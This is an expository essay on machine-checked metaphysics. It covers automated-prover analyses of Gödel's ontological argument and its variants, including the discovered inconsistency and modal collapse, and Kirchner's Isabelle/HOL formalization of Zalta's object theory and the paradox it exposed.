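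Benzmüller ran the program on the Isabelle files for the *Notes*, his 2025 study of Gödel's ontological argument with the logician Dana Scott. The files contain 427 facts, including axioms and the equations that come from definitions. The program certified 313 without changes. None of the other 114 had a nominal in a position the program counts. In 112 of them, an automated prover had introduced a new term, typically a name for an object known to exist, and in the other two it had used a constant from Isabelle's library. Benzmüller supplied new proofs of all 114 statements, and the program certified those. Every statement proved in the *Notes* therefore has a proof whose substitutions stay within the modal language.

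The split between 313 and 114 is less certain than that conclusion. An earlier version of the paper reported 403 and 24, because the program then skipped the auxiliary lemmas that automated provers leave behind. Benzmüller says that deciding which substitutions count is a judgement, and nobody has validated that judgement independently of the program. The replacement proofs are better evidence, as are the results of a second program that he ran on a Lean version of the *Notes*. It checked 252 substitutions in explicitly written proofs and flagged none.

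The test also led to a better proof. The *Notes* had used symmetry to prove one version of the claim that a God-like being possibly exists. Benzmüller found a proof without symmetry, but the test flagged it because it substituted "being at a successor of w", the same term as in the derivation of reflexivity. This prompted a search that found a simpler proof, which holds in K.

### A sentence that the embedding proves too easily

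Benzmüller shows by example that nominals can change which modal sentences one can prove. The example is the sentence "at every world, some true proposition is maximally specific". A proposition p is maximally specific if it is true at some world and every other proposition is either true at all the worlds where p is true or false at all of them. The modal language can express this using quantifiers over propositions and an equality sign between them.

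The embedding proves the sentence immediately. At any world w, the proof uses the nominal for w, which is true only at w. Every proposition is either true or false at w, so none can divide the nominal into smaller cases.

Now let each world be an infinite sequence of coin tosses, with every world accessible from every other, and admit only propositions that depend on finitely many tosses. "The first toss is heads" is one such proposition. If a proposition depends only on the first n tosses, then "toss n + 1 is heads" is true at some of the worlds where that proposition is true and false at others. So no proposition is maximally specific, and the sentence is false at every world. Benzmüller proves that every formula of the modal language nonetheless denotes one of the admitted propositions.

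This does not contradict the faithfulness theorem, because the coin-toss model is not a Henkin model. HOL can form the term λu. (u = w), and every term must denote something in a Henkin model, so every Henkin model contains the nominals, which the coin-toss model lacks. Anyone who uses the embedding with quantifiers over propositions therefore assumes that there are propositions specific enough to single out one world, which is a substantive claim in metaphysics.

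The example also exposed a gap in the test. Benzmüller had conjectured that any proof that used a nominal would contain a substitution that the program would flag. Björn Lindheim, working with AI agents, refuted this by proving the sentence about maximally specific propositions in a way that the program accepted. The corrected program flagged his proof, but one can move the nominal to a part of the proof where no check of substitutions alone will find it. Benzmüller therefore added a stricter check that covers terms throughout the proof. He proved that if a proof passes this check, its theorem is true in every model of the axioms that is closed under the modal language, including models without nominals. Four more proofs in the *Notes* failed the check, and he had replacements that pass.

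Even with the stricter certificate, someone would still have to write out a derivation in a modal proof system. A flag does not show that a theorem needs a nominal, since another proof may do without one. The program can also flag a harmless term because of its form. For example, it flags λu. ∀v (F v → G u) because the term mentions two worlds at once, although the modal language can express the same proposition as "if F is true at some world, then G".

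## Gödel's ontological argument, checked and repaired by machine

In spring 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel asked Dana Scott, then a colleague in Princeton, to preserve some of his papers in case he fell ill or died. One of them sketched a proof that God exists. Gödel wanted it kept confidential, but Scott discussed a slightly modified version in a seminar. In *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, Benzmüller and Scott (2025) write that Scott still feels embarrassed about this. Philosophers have argued about the proof ever since the seminar.

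Leibniz had found that Anselm's argument assumes God is possible, and Gödel wanted to close that gap. He first derives God's possibility from axioms about "positive" properties, then derives God's necessary existence from that possibility. The argument quantifies over properties and uses the modal operators □ and ◇, so provers could not handle it until the shallow embedding let them work in higher-order modal logic.

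### The axioms and the proof

Gödel left "positive" undefined, apart from a comment that he meant it in a moral and aesthetic sense. Write P(φ) for "φ is a positive property" and ¬φ for the property of lacking φ. Scott's version has five axioms, which hold at every world and for all properties φ and ψ, and three definitions:

- A1: P(¬φ) ↔ ¬P(φ). Exactly one of a property and its negation is positive.
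- A2: P(φ) ∧ □∀x (φ(x) → ψ(x)) → P(ψ). Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is positive.
- God-like: G(x) ↔ ∀φ (P(φ) → φ(x)). A God-like being has every positive property.
- A3: P(G). Being God-like is positive.
- A4: P(φ) → □P(φ). Positive properties are necessarily positive.
- Essence: φ ess x ↔ φ(x) ∧ ∀ψ (ψ(x) → □∀y (φ(y) → ψ(y))). An essence of x is a property that x has and that necessarily implies every property x has.
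- Necessary existence: NE(x) ↔ ∀φ (φ ess x → □∃y φ(y)). Necessarily, something has each of x's essences.
- A5: P(NE). Necessary existence is positive.

The conclusion is □∃x G(x), and the proof takes five steps:

1. Every positive property is possibly exemplified. Suppose φ is positive but nothing could have it. Then, trivially, φ necessarily implies every property. By A2 every property is positive, which contradicts A1.
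2. By A3 being God-like is positive, so by step 1 a God-like being is possible.
3. If g is God-like, then G is an essence of g. Let ψ be any property of g. If ψ were not positive, ¬ψ would be, and g would have ¬ψ. So ψ is positive, and by A4 necessarily so. At every accessible world, then, every God-like being has ψ.
4. If a God-like being g exists, then necessarily one exists. By A5, g has necessary existence, and G is one of its essences.
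5. Take any world w. By step 2 a God-like being exists at some world v accessible from w, and by step 4 it is necessary at v that one exists. If accessibility is symmetric, w is accessible from v, so a God-like being exists at w too. This holds for every w, so a God-like being necessarily exists.

Gödel's manuscript differs from Scott's version in two places. Instead of A3, it has an axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, and a footnote adds "and for any number of summands". Being God-like means having the conjunction of all positive properties, so A3 follows. Gödel's definition of essence also omits the clause φ(x), which requires x to have the property.

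### What the provers did in 2014

In *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo wrote out a detailed proof of Scott's version by hand, then gave the argument to two provers, LEO-II and Satallax. Both proved step 1 within about a tenth of a second. LEO-II proved step 3 in about 19 seconds, and Satallax did so almost instantly. Both also proved the conclusion when given steps 2 and 3 as premises. Neither could prove it from the axioms alone, so the programs filled in the reasoning between intermediate results that people had chosen. Nitpick confirmed that the axioms are consistent.

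The experiments also showed that the argument does not need S5, the logic in which philosophers had studied it and which some had criticized as too strong. Steps 1 to 4 go through in K, and step 5 needs only symmetry, so the weaker logic KB is enough. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo conclude that the criticism is "provably pointless", but that goes too far. The result answers critics who doubt that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, because KB does not contain that principle. Critics who doubt symmetry still have a case, because Nitpick refutes the conclusion in K.

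Benzmüller and Scott give such a countermodel. It has two worlds, a and b. Each is accessible from itself, and b is accessible from a but not vice versa. A God-like being exists only at b, so its existence is possible at a and necessary at b. Accessibility in this model is reflexive and transitive, so Scott's version fails in S4 too.

### An essence that nobody has

Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo also tested Gödel's own definition of essence, which omits the clause φ(x). After 7.5 seconds, LEO-II reported that the axioms contradict each other. According to *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, commentators had overlooked the contradiction since the early 1970s. The two researchers needed a long time to understand the prover's refutation.

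The trouble comes from the empty property, which nothing could have. Being different from oneself is an example. The contradiction arises as follows:

1. The empty property necessarily implies every property, because there can be no counterexample. By Gödel's definition it is therefore an essence of everything.
2. If x has necessary existence, then necessarily something has each of x's essences. So, necessarily, something has the empty property.
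3. That is impossible, so nothing can have necessary existence.
4. But necessary existence is positive by A5, and every positive property is possibly exemplified.

Line 3 has one loophole at any world from which no world is accessible, because every statement is trivially necessary there, even a contradiction. The axioms close this loophole because they imply that at every world something is possible, which requires an accessible world. The contradiction therefore arises even in K.

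Scott's clause requires an essence of x to be a property that x has. Nothing has the empty property, so line 1 fails. Scott had added the clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. The philosopher Robert Adams had noted that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of everything, with undesirable results, but he did not derive an inconsistency. Historians have since found the clause in Gödel's earlier notes, which suggests that he left it out by mistake in 1970, although Benzmüller and Scott leave open whether the omission was deliberate. Readers can recheck the refutation in *Theory GoedelVariantHOML1poss*, an Isabelle file in the Archive of Formal Proofs that proves the lemma about the empty property in one line and then derives "False".

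Finding this error was the provers' most original contribution to the debate. The error did little damage to Gödel's idea, because a three-symbol change fixes it and most commentators had been discussing Scott's version anyway.

### Why everything becomes necessary

The philosopher Howard Sobel raised a more serious objection, which also applies to Scott's version. Suppose it is raining. Everything then has the property of being such that it is raining. The theorem implies that there is a God-like being, so this being has that property too. Being God-like is an essence of this being, so necessarily every God-like being has the property. Since there is necessarily a God-like being, it is necessarily raining.

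The same reasoning works for any truth p, so the axioms imply p → □p, a result called modal collapse. The provers derived it in 2014 from the theorem and step 3, though *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (2019) reports that Isabelle needed a little interactive help.

Most defenders of the argument cannot accept this consequence. If it holds, God could not have refrained from creating the world, and nobody could ever have acted differently. It also undermines the argument's strategy, because if all truths are necessary, then whatever is possible is true. Step 2 then already amounts to the claim that God exists, which people who would ordinarily grant that God is possible have not granted.

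Gödel may not have minded. The philosopher Srećko Kovač argues from Gödel's texts that he intended the collapse, and Benzmüller and Scott find it reasonable to assume so. Other philosophers have changed the axioms to avoid it:

| Author | Main change to Scott's version |
|---|---|
| C. Anthony Anderson | A property and its negation can both fail to be positive. A God-like being has exactly the positive properties necessarily, and an essence implies only the properties a thing has necessarily. |
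| Melvin Fitting | Positivity applies to the set of things that have a property, and not to the property as a concept. |
| Petr Hájek (first version) | One weaker axiom replaces A1 and A2: if a positive property necessarily implies ψ, then ¬ψ is not positive. A God-like being has necessarily exactly the properties that some positive property implies. |
| Frode Bjørdal | "God-like" is the undefined term, and a property is positive if, necessarily, every God-like being has it. |

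Anderson's change blocks the argument about the rain because the God-like being's essence implies only the properties it has necessarily, and it is only contingently such that it is raining. Fitting's change instead replaces the property with the set of things that have it, which on a rainy day is the set of all things. Every God-like being at every world belongs to that set, whatever the weather is there.

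### Which axiom is responsible

Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Gomes argued in 2026 that no such repair removes the underlying cause of the problem. They start by observing that Gödel's positive properties form an ultrafilter, a collection that contains the universal property but not the empty one, contains either a given property or its negation but never both, and is closed under implication and conjunction. In their view, modal collapse is intrinsic to any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God, meaning that the positive properties are exactly those God has.

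In *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, Benzmüller (2026) refutes this with a small model. It has two worlds, each accessible from both, that contain the same single individual. The positive properties at each world are exactly those the individual has there. They form an ultrafilter at each world, and the individual is God-like at both, so a God-like being necessarily exists. But it can rain at one world and not at the other, so whether it rains is contingent. The model satisfies a simplified theory that omits the notions of essence and necessary existence but still proves, in the modal logic K, that God necessarily exists. *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer* had explored variants of this kind in 2020.

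The model violates one of Scott's axioms, A4, because being such that it is raining is positive at the rainy world but not at the dry one. Benzmüller proves that A4 and modal collapse are equivalent if the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world. Collapse trivially implies A4. To show that A4 implies collapse, suppose it is raining at w. Then everything at w is such that it is raining, so this property is positive at w, because the universal property is. By A4, it is also positive at every accessible world. If it were dry at one of them, nothing there would have the property, so the empty property would be positive there, which is impossible in an ultrafilter. So it is raining at every accessible world.

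This derivation does not involve God. It shows that A4 covers artificial properties that merely record how things happen to be, a fact the axiom's defenders have overlooked. The axiom sounds harmless for properties such as wisdom, which are good or bad whatever the circumstances.

### The dispute between Anderson and Hájek

Anderson and Hájek also disagreed about how many axioms the repaired argument needs. In *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*, Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo used the provers and Nitpick to check versions by Anderson, Hájek and Bjørdal, and found all of them consistent and free of modal collapse.

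The controversy began when the logician Roberto Magari claimed that Gödel's axioms prove God's existence without A4 and A5. The study refutes this for Scott's version, where the proof needs both. Hájek made a stronger claim about Anderson's version, that its other axioms imply A4 and A5. Anderson and Michael Gettings replied that this is true only if the same individuals exist in every possible world. Hájek accepted the correction and designed new versions that used the two axioms.

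The provers confirmed Hájek's original claim by deriving A4 and A5 from the other axioms of Anderson's version, whether or not every possible world contains the same individuals. A5 follows in the modal logic K, and A4 follows in a logic whose accessibility relation is symmetric and transitive. In Hájek's first new version, the two axioms no longer follow from the others, but the conclusion can be proved without them, which he had not noticed.

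His second new version had a different flaw. He replaced "being God-like is positive" with an axiom meant to be stronger, "being God-like and actually existing is positive". Nitpick found a model in which the new axiom is true and the old one false. This is possible because he had dropped A2, so a positive property can imply one that is not positive.

One result of the study deserves less trust. Anderson remarked in a footnote that only two of the quantifiers need to range over existing individuals, and that the others may range over all possible ones. Benzmüller and colleagues report a countermodel to God's existence on this reading, taking the two quantifiers to be those in the conclusion and in the definition of essence. But in the passage that Benzmüller and Scott quote, Anderson names the conclusion and the definition of *necessary existence*. If the quantifier in that definition is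 the restricted one, the conclusion does follow in S5, because a possible God-like being has necessary existence, which guarantees an existing God-like being at every accessible world. So the countermodel, at least as they describe it, seems to refute something Anderson did not propose.

### Three questions left open in 2025

Benzmüller and Scott's *Notes* went back to Gödel's manuscript, with its conjunction axiom, and repaired the inconsistency in two ways. One version adds Scott's clause to the definition of essence. The other keeps Gödel's definition and changes the meaning of "necessarily implies", so that the empty property implies nothing. Both versions prove God's necessary existence, and modal collapse with it, if accessibility is symmetric. Three questions remained:

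- With the definition of essence repaired, does God's possible existence imply God's necessary existence in S4, where accessibility need not be symmetric?
- With implication repaired, does the same hold, and are any two essences of a thing equivalent?
- If Gödel's conjunction axiom replaces A3 in Scott's version, does God necessarily exist in S4?

Nitpick easily found S4 countermodels for Scott's version with A3, such as the one with worlds a and b. With the conjunction axiom, Nitpick found no countermodel and the provers found no proof.

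In September 2026 Benzmüller answered yes to all three questions in *Proofs Without Nominals*. The proofs need no condition on accessibility at all, so they work in K. His first proof of God's existence, slightly simplified, relies on a curious application of the conjunction axiom. This axiom applies to any collection of properties, and the collection may differ from world to world. If all its members are positive at a world, then any property that is necessarily their conjunction is positive there. The proof goes:

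1. Suppose no God-like being exists at w. Let χ be the property of being such that no God-like being exists.
2. Take a collection that is empty at worlds without a God-like being and contains both G and ¬G at worlds with one. A conjunction of no properties holds of everything, because it sets no condition that a thing could fail. So where the collection is empty, its conjunction and χ both hold of everything. Elsewhere, both hold of nothing. Hence χ is necessarily the conjunction of the collection.
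3. At w the collection is empty, so it has no member that is not positive. By the conjunction axiom, χ is positive at w.
4. Necessarily, whatever has χ is not God-like. By A2, ¬G is positive at w. But G is positive too, which contradicts A1.

So a God-like being exists at w, and w could be any world. Benzmüller considers this proof too easy to convince anyone, and he is right. Step 3 makes the absence of God a positive property only because an empty collection contains no property that isn't positive. Gödel's "any number of summands" need not include zero. The axiom also seems too strong, because when applied to collections with no members and with one member, it yields God's possible existence from A1 alone, whereas Gödel's argument uses A2 for this step.

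### At least two conjuncts

Benzmüller therefore restricted the axiom to collections with at least two different members at the world in question. In the modified proof, he replaces the empty collection at w with one containing the universal property and some other positive property ψ, and χ becomes "no God-like being exists, and ψ". The remaining steps work as before. A separate argument covers worlds where the universal property is the only positive one. The answers to the questions about repaired essence and about Scott's version therefore still hold in K.

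The version with repaired implication does worse, since under the restricted axiom it no longer proves that God is possible. The countermodel has one world, in which nothing exists, and the only positive property is the empty one. Benzmüller recovers the result by using the changed implication only in the definition of essence and ordinary implication in A2. He acknowledges that this is a new theory, so his positive answer under the restricted axiom addresses a slightly different question from the one in the *Notes*.

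The restriction excludes less than it appears to. One of the two conjuncts in the modified proof is the universal property, which adds nothing to a conjunction. Björn Lindheim later proved that the restricted and unrestricted conjunction axioms are equivalent given the other axioms, both in the version with the repaired definition of essence and in Benzmüller's new theory. The conjunction of no properties is therefore still positive, but this now follows from the other axioms. Readers who find it absurd that God's absence could count as positive have to look for the fault somewhere other than the empty collection.

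A likelier explanation is the freedom to choose a different collection at each world. If the members must also be positive at every accessible world, the proof fails for both the version with repaired essence and Scott's version. Nitpick then finds S4 countermodels again, as Benzmüller and Scott had expected, and the argument again needs symmetry. Benzmüller prefers the two-conjunct reading because nothing in Gödel's footnote suggests the extra requirement. This is reasonable, but the footnote has only six words and does not mention possible worlds, so whether the argument works in S4 depends on how one interprets what Gödel left unstated.

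Benzmüller proved every theorem in both Isabelle and Lean, with the help of an AI assistant. The Lean work builds on *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026), which rewrote the *Notes* for that system. The countermodels come from Nitpick. Lean has no counterpart to Nitpick, but Benzmüller also wrote out the model with the empty world in Lean and checked it there. Proving the theorems in both systems guards against an error in one kernel or one embedding, but not against a misreading of Gödel's footnote, because both files are based on the same interpretation of it.

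### What this shows about God

An obvious objection is that this work only moves the dispute from God's existence to the axioms, since atheists can accept every verified proof and still reject A1 or A5. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo said in 2014 that discussing the concepts and axioms remains a human responsibility. Benzmüller's *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* leaves the new variants for theologians and philosophers to investigate.

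The formal results support this complaint more strongly than its proponents usually claim. Benzmüller and Scott restated Gödel's axioms in terms of negative properties and derived the necessary existence of an "Evil-like" being. This being has the same properties as the God-like being, because the axioms differ only in the label.

Scott's axioms are also all true in a model where the God-like being is a pebble. In this model, each world is accessible only from itself, the pebble exists at every world, and a property is positive at a world exactly when the pebble has it there. Provided that every set of worlds counts as a proposition, every S5 model of the axioms has this form, with some existing thing in the role of the pebble. Modal collapse rules out access from one world to another, and A1 ensures that the positive properties are just those of the God-like being. The religious content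 therefore comes entirely from the claim that "positive" means something like "good", and no one has used a prover to examine that claim.

Formalization is still useful, whether or not God exists, because it shows where a disagreement lies. For four decades people could defend or attack Gödel's manuscript without knowing that its axioms were contradictory and so implied everything. Critics of S5 now know that they have to object to symmetry. Defenders who believe that God created the world freely know that they must change A1, A4 or the kind of thing that can be positive, and that Anderson and Fitting have shown how to do this without losing the conclusion.

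This reply seems right about the argument, but disagreements about the axioms are hard to settle. Few people have an opinion on whether exactly one of being left-handed and not being left-handed is positive, and those who accept A1 may do so because they already accept the theology. The proofs do give a reason to reject Scott's axioms, which imply that nothing could have been otherwise. Anyone who is more confident that it might not have rained today than that all five axioms are true should conclude that at least one of them is false. This reason doesn't apply to Anderson's and Fitting's versions, which don't have this implication, and philosophers still have to decide whether to believe their axioms.

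## A complete theory of metaphysics in a proof assistant

Object theory is a whole system of metaphysics, whereas Gödel's argument has only five axioms and one conclusion. Fitelson and Zalta had already formalized a fragment of object theory in Prover9. Zalta uses the theory to derive theorems about possible worlds, Platonic Forms, fictional characters and numbers, and he regularly revises the online monograph that sets out its current version, *Principia Logico-Metaphysica*. Daniel Kirchner, who took Benzmüller's lecture course on computational metaphysics in 2016, spent the following years formalizing the theory in Isabelle/HOL. Early on, he found that the version he was working from was inconsistent.

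### Exemplifying and encoding

Most people will agree that Sherlock Holmes is a detective, although he is fictional. Zalta explains this with an idea from the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally, that there are two ways of having a property. Pinkerton, a real detective, **exemplifies** being a detective, which is the ordinary way and which Zalta writes as Fx. Holmes **encodes** being a detective, written xF, which means that this is one of the properties that make him the character he is. Holmes exemplifies other properties. *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) gives the examples of being a fictional character and having no mass, although Holmes encodes having a mass.

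Every object exemplifies either a given property or its negation, but an object may encode neither. *Theory Thesis*, the source file of Kirchner's master's thesis, notes that Holmes encodes neither having a mole on his left foot nor lacking one. An object can also encode properties that nothing could exemplify together. One abstract object encodes only two properties, being a circle and being square, and people can reason about it without contradiction because it doesn't exemplify either.

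In object theory E!x means "x is concrete". An object is ordinary, O!x, if it could be concrete, and abstract, A!x, if it could not. Ordinary objects encode nothing. For abstract objects there is a comprehension principle, which holds for every condition φ on properties that does not itself mention x:

∃x (A!x ∧ ∀F (xF ↔ φ))

For each condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet it. Abstract objects are identical if they necessarily encode the same properties, so each condition yields exactly one such object.

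Zalta's definition of a possible world shows how the principle works. For any proposition p there is a property of being such that p, written [λx p]. One example is the property of being such that it is raining, which the argument for modal collapse used. If an abstract object encodes [λx p], then p is true in that object. By comprehension, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties F satisfying the condition "F is the property of being such that p, for some true p". This object is the actual world. A possible world is an abstract object that encodes only properties of the form [λx p], and is such that the propositions true in it could have been all and only the true propositions. Zalta proves from these definitions that a proposition is necessary if and only if it is true in every possible world. The shallow embedding of modal logic instead takes worlds as given and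 defines necessity in terms of them.

### Why the usual embedding fails

The usual embedding represents properties as functions, and higher-order logic (HOL) treats functions with the same values as identical. Object theory draws finer distinctions, which is why logicians call it hyperintensional. For example, nothing could be a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves, or a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If properties were functions, being such a barber and being such a set would therefore be the same property. In object theory, properties are identical only if necessarily the same objects encode them, and a barber in a story can encode the first property without encoding anything about sets.

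Complex terms cause more trouble. The notation [λx φ] turns a formula into a name for the property of being an x such that φ. A rule called β-conversion states that an object exemplifies this property exactly when φ is true of the object. If every formula names a property in this way, the theory is contradictory, as the philosophers Romane Clark and George Boolos discovered independently:

1. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, [λx ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx)].
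2. By comprehension, some abstract object a encodes K and nothing else.
3. Suppose a exemplifies K. Then a encodes a property that it does not exemplify. K is the only property a encodes, so a does not exemplify K after all.
4. Suppose instead that a does not exemplify K. Then a encodes a property that it does not exemplify, namely K. So a exemplifies K.

Zalta had avoided this paradox by banning encoding formulas from λ-terms. HOL cannot include this ban, because in HOL ∀x φ is a statement about the function λx. φ, so any formula that follows a quantifier also yields a function. Oppenheimer and Zalta concluded in 2011 that logics based on relations are more fundamental than logics based on functions, such as HOL. Benzmüller's first attempts to embed object theory ran into the paradox, according to *Theory Thesis*, and Kirchner proved them inconsistent in his final project for the lecture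 course.

### A model with proxies

Kirchner's solution adapts a model of object theory proposed by the logician Peter Aczel. He built it in HOL as follows:

1. Start with basic items called urelements, some ordinary and some special, along with a set of possible worlds and a set of "states".
2. A proposition is a function from states and worlds to truth values, and one state counts as actual. Two propositions can have the same truth value at every world in the actual state but differ in another state. Necessarily equivalent propositions can therefore be distinct.
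3. A property is a function from urelements to propositions.
4. An ordinary object is an ordinary urelement, and an abstract object is a set of properties.
5. Each abstract object has a special urelement as its proxy.
6. An abstract object encodes the properties in its set and exemplifies the properties that are true of its proxy.

Comprehension holds in this model because every condition on properties determines a set of properties. The model needs the proxies because an object can both encode and exemplify the same property. For instance, the object that encodes only the property of being abstract is itself abstract. If properties were ordinary sets of the objects that exemplify them, this object would be a member of one of its own members, which standard set theory forbids.

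There are more sets of properties than urelements, so some abstract objects share a proxy and exemplify exactly the same properties. The formula in K, ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx), can still be true of one object and false of another with the same proxy. HOL's own λ turns this formula into a function on objects, so quantifiers still work. Kirchner and colleagues define a separate λ for object theory's λ-terms, and it always produces a function on urelements. Such a function has the same value for objects that share a proxy, so β-conversion fails for K, which blocks the paradox.

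### Reasoning only from the theory's axioms

Some statements are true in a model but don't follow from the theory's axioms. In this model, for example, "x encodes F" is equivalent to "F is a member of x", but object theory has no theorem that an abstract object is a set of properties. Kirchner and his co-authors call such results artifactual theorems. They had no proof that everything expressible in object theory and true in all of Aczel's models follows from the axioms, so they could not rely on the model alone. Kirchner therefore added an abstraction layer, a set of axioms and rules that the user proves once from the model and then reasons from without referring to the model.

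Kirchner and colleagues illustrate this with their simple embedding of S5, in which □p means that p is true at every world. From this definition the user proves three axioms:

- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □p → p
- ◇p → □◇p

The user then proves the axioms of propositional logic and two rules: q follows from p and p → q, and □p follows if p holds at every world. The user must also prove from the definitions that p → q follows if q can be derived by assuming p. After that, the user never expands the definition of □, so every further proof corresponds to a derivation in S5.

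The layer for object theory works in the same way, with many more axioms. Benzmüller's audit of the *Notes* searched finished proofs for terms foreign to modal logic, whereas an abstraction layer keeps such terms out from the start. Users can still go beneath the layer to prove something about the theory. Kirchner did so to prove that for each abstract object that Zalta defines as a world, there is a primitive world of the model with the same truths, and vice versa.

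### How the paradox came back

Zalta's ban on encoding formulas in λ-terms applied only to subformulas, and by the theory's definition a formula inside a definite description ("the y such that …") was not a subformula of the sentence around it. The October 2016 version of the *Principia* therefore allowed λ-terms that contained encoding formulas within a description.

Kirchner wanted to show that β-conversion holds in his model for every λ-term the theory allowed. He could not prove it for terms in which the λ binds a variable inside a description. He used Isabelle to show that β-conversion can fail for these terms in an Aczel model. He then assumed that it holds for them and derived a contradiction using only the rules of the abstraction layer, so the proof could be read as an ordinary proof in object theory.

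The argument rebuilds K from permitted parts:

1. Let G be a property that everything has, such as being such that every proposition implies itself.
2. Let K′ be the property [λx G(ιy (y = x ∧ ∃F (xF ∧ ¬Fx)))]. In words, the thing that is identical to x, and is such that x encodes a property x does not exemplify, has G.
3. If x does encode a property that it does not exemplify, exactly one thing fits the description, namely x. Everything has G, so x has K′.
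4. If x does not encode such a property, nothing fits the description. A simple sentence about "the y" is then false, so x does not have K′.
5. K′ therefore applies to exactly the objects that K was meant to apply to, and the object that encodes only K′ leads to the same contradiction.

Step 4 uses the rule about empty descriptions that also gave Oppenheimer and Zalta their one-premise version of Anselm's argument.

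Kirchner (2017), in *Representation and Partial Automation of the Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Isabelle/HOL*, calls the paradox the project's most notable result and says the embedding played a vital part in its discovery. A person found the paradox after noticing that the proof of a routine lemma failed and asking why, whereas in the discovery about Gödel's manuscript, LEO-II produced a refutation that people then had to decipher. Someone reading the *Principia* could have found the loophole on paper, but building the model forced Kirchner to check every kind of λ-term, including ones that no important theorem used.

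### What Zalta revised

Kirchner could immediately offer several repairs. Zalta eventually lifted the ban on encoding formulas in λ-terms and gave up the assumption that every λ-term names a property. Object theory already had a free logic, in which terms may refer to nothing, for descriptions such as "the largest number". Zalta extended this logic to λ-terms and restricted β-conversion to the terms that denote something. Clark and Boolos's argument then becomes a harmless proof that the property K does not exist. Kirchner and colleagues report that the repaired theory lost no important theorems.

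The model also suggested which λ-terms fail to denote. Kirchner and colleagues state the condition for [λx φ] as follows, where φ(x) and φ(y) are the same formula applied to two objects:

∃x ∃y (□∀F (Fx ↔ Fy) ∧ ¬(φ(x) ↔ φ(y)))

A term fails to denote if its formula is true of only one of two objects that necessarily exemplify the same properties. Since K does not exist, there must be two such objects, and they must be distinct. They differ in what they encode. Anyone who agrees with Leibniz that distinct things always differ in some property they exemplify must therefore reject object theory.

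Because some terms may not denote anything, the theory needed a way to express that something exists. Logicians usually define "t exists" as "something is identical to t". Zalta instead defines existence using the theory's two ways of having a property. An individual exists if it exemplifies some property, a property exists if some object encodes it, and a proposition p exists if the property [λx p] does. To extend this definition to relations, he allowed several objects to encode a relation together. The usual definition then follows as a theorem.

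Another revision started as a programming shortcut. In the old theory, formulas that contained encoding did not denote propositions. Representing them separately would have required two versions of every connective and quantifier, so Kirchner used one type for all formulas. He then noticed that his models assigned a proposition to every formula. Zalta changed the theory to match, so its theorem about necessity and possible worlds now also covers claims such as "Holmes encodes being a detective".

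The models also led the collaborators to raise the *Principia*'s minimum number of properties from six to 16. Under one of Zalta's axioms, there could have been a concrete thing that is not actually concrete. This requires at least two possible worlds, and rules out the modal collapse that follows from Scott's axioms. The thing in question is ordinary, and by comprehension there is also an abstract object, so a model needs at least two urelements as well. A property assigns a truth value to each of the four pairs of an urelement and a world, so there are at least 2⁴ = 16 properties. Counting functions in a model does not by itself prove anything in object theory, but the collaborators then found a proof from the axioms.

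### Deriving the natural numbers

The first implementation covered chapters 7 to 9 of the *Principia*. Kirchner's 527-page doctoral thesis (2022) went much further, reaching the natural numbers in chapter 14. In a printout of the Isabelle files, the general deductive system takes up about 140 pages and possible worlds about 50.

Frege had hoped to derive arithmetic from logic, but his system turned out to be inconsistent. Uri Nodelman and Zalta carry out his derivation in object theory instead. Roughly, they identify the number of planets with the abstract object that encodes exactly those properties that as many ordinary objects have as there are planets. Zero encodes the properties that no ordinary object has. The goal is to prove the Dedekind–Peano postulates:

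- Zero is a number.
- Zero is not the successor of any number.
- Every number has exactly one successor.
- Different numbers have different successors.
- If zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it.

The proof requires more than comprehension for abstract objects. These numbers count only ordinary objects, so if there were finitely many ordinary objects, there would be finitely many numbers. Zalta therefore assumes, in effect, that there could always have been one more concrete thing. The proof also requires the relation "m immediately precedes n" to exist, which is no longer guaranteed because its definition involves encoding.

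Kirchner obtained the relation "immediately precedes" between numbers from a stronger comprehension principle for relations. The principle rests on an axiom about any two abstract objects that exemplify the same properties. For any property F, if one of the objects encodes every property that necessarily applies to the same ordinary objects as F, so does the other. The same holds for encoding at least one such property. Whether a number encodes a property depends only on which ordinary objects have it, so no other abstract object exemplifies exactly the same properties as a number. The formula for "immediately precedes" therefore cannot distinguish between two objects that exemplify the same properties, and the relation exists. In *Computer-Verified Foundations of Metaphysics*, Kirchner (2024) counts a better understanding of when relations exist among the project's main benefits.

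Isabelle verified the derivation of the postulates but did not discover it. The user writes out the main steps in notation close to Zalta's, and automated tools fill in the small ones. For example, the Isabelle file *Theory AOT_misc* contains a proof that whatever could number an empty property is zero. Part of the proof shows that no ordinary object is distinct from itself, and Isabelle's built-in provers supply the few lines of logic needed. In the first implementation, a small prover that Kirchner wrote also proved the tautologies of propositional logic automatically. The formal proofs in that implementation were about as long as the ones on paper, and several were shorter.

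### What a consistency proof is worth here

Kirchner proved the axioms of object theory from definitions in HOL, so any contradiction in the theory would yield a contradiction in HOL. Logicians call this consistency relative to HOL. Mathematicians and engineers have used HOL heavily for decades, so this relative consistency is about as much assurance as anyone can expect.

Metaphysicians rarely have a proof that their theory is consistent. Such a proof is especially important for object theory, because a principle that supplies an object for every condition resembles the principles that made Frege's system and naive set theory inconsistent. The October 2016 version shows that careful authors can miss a contradiction for years. The embedding also lets Zalta test a proposed axiom in the model before he adopts it.

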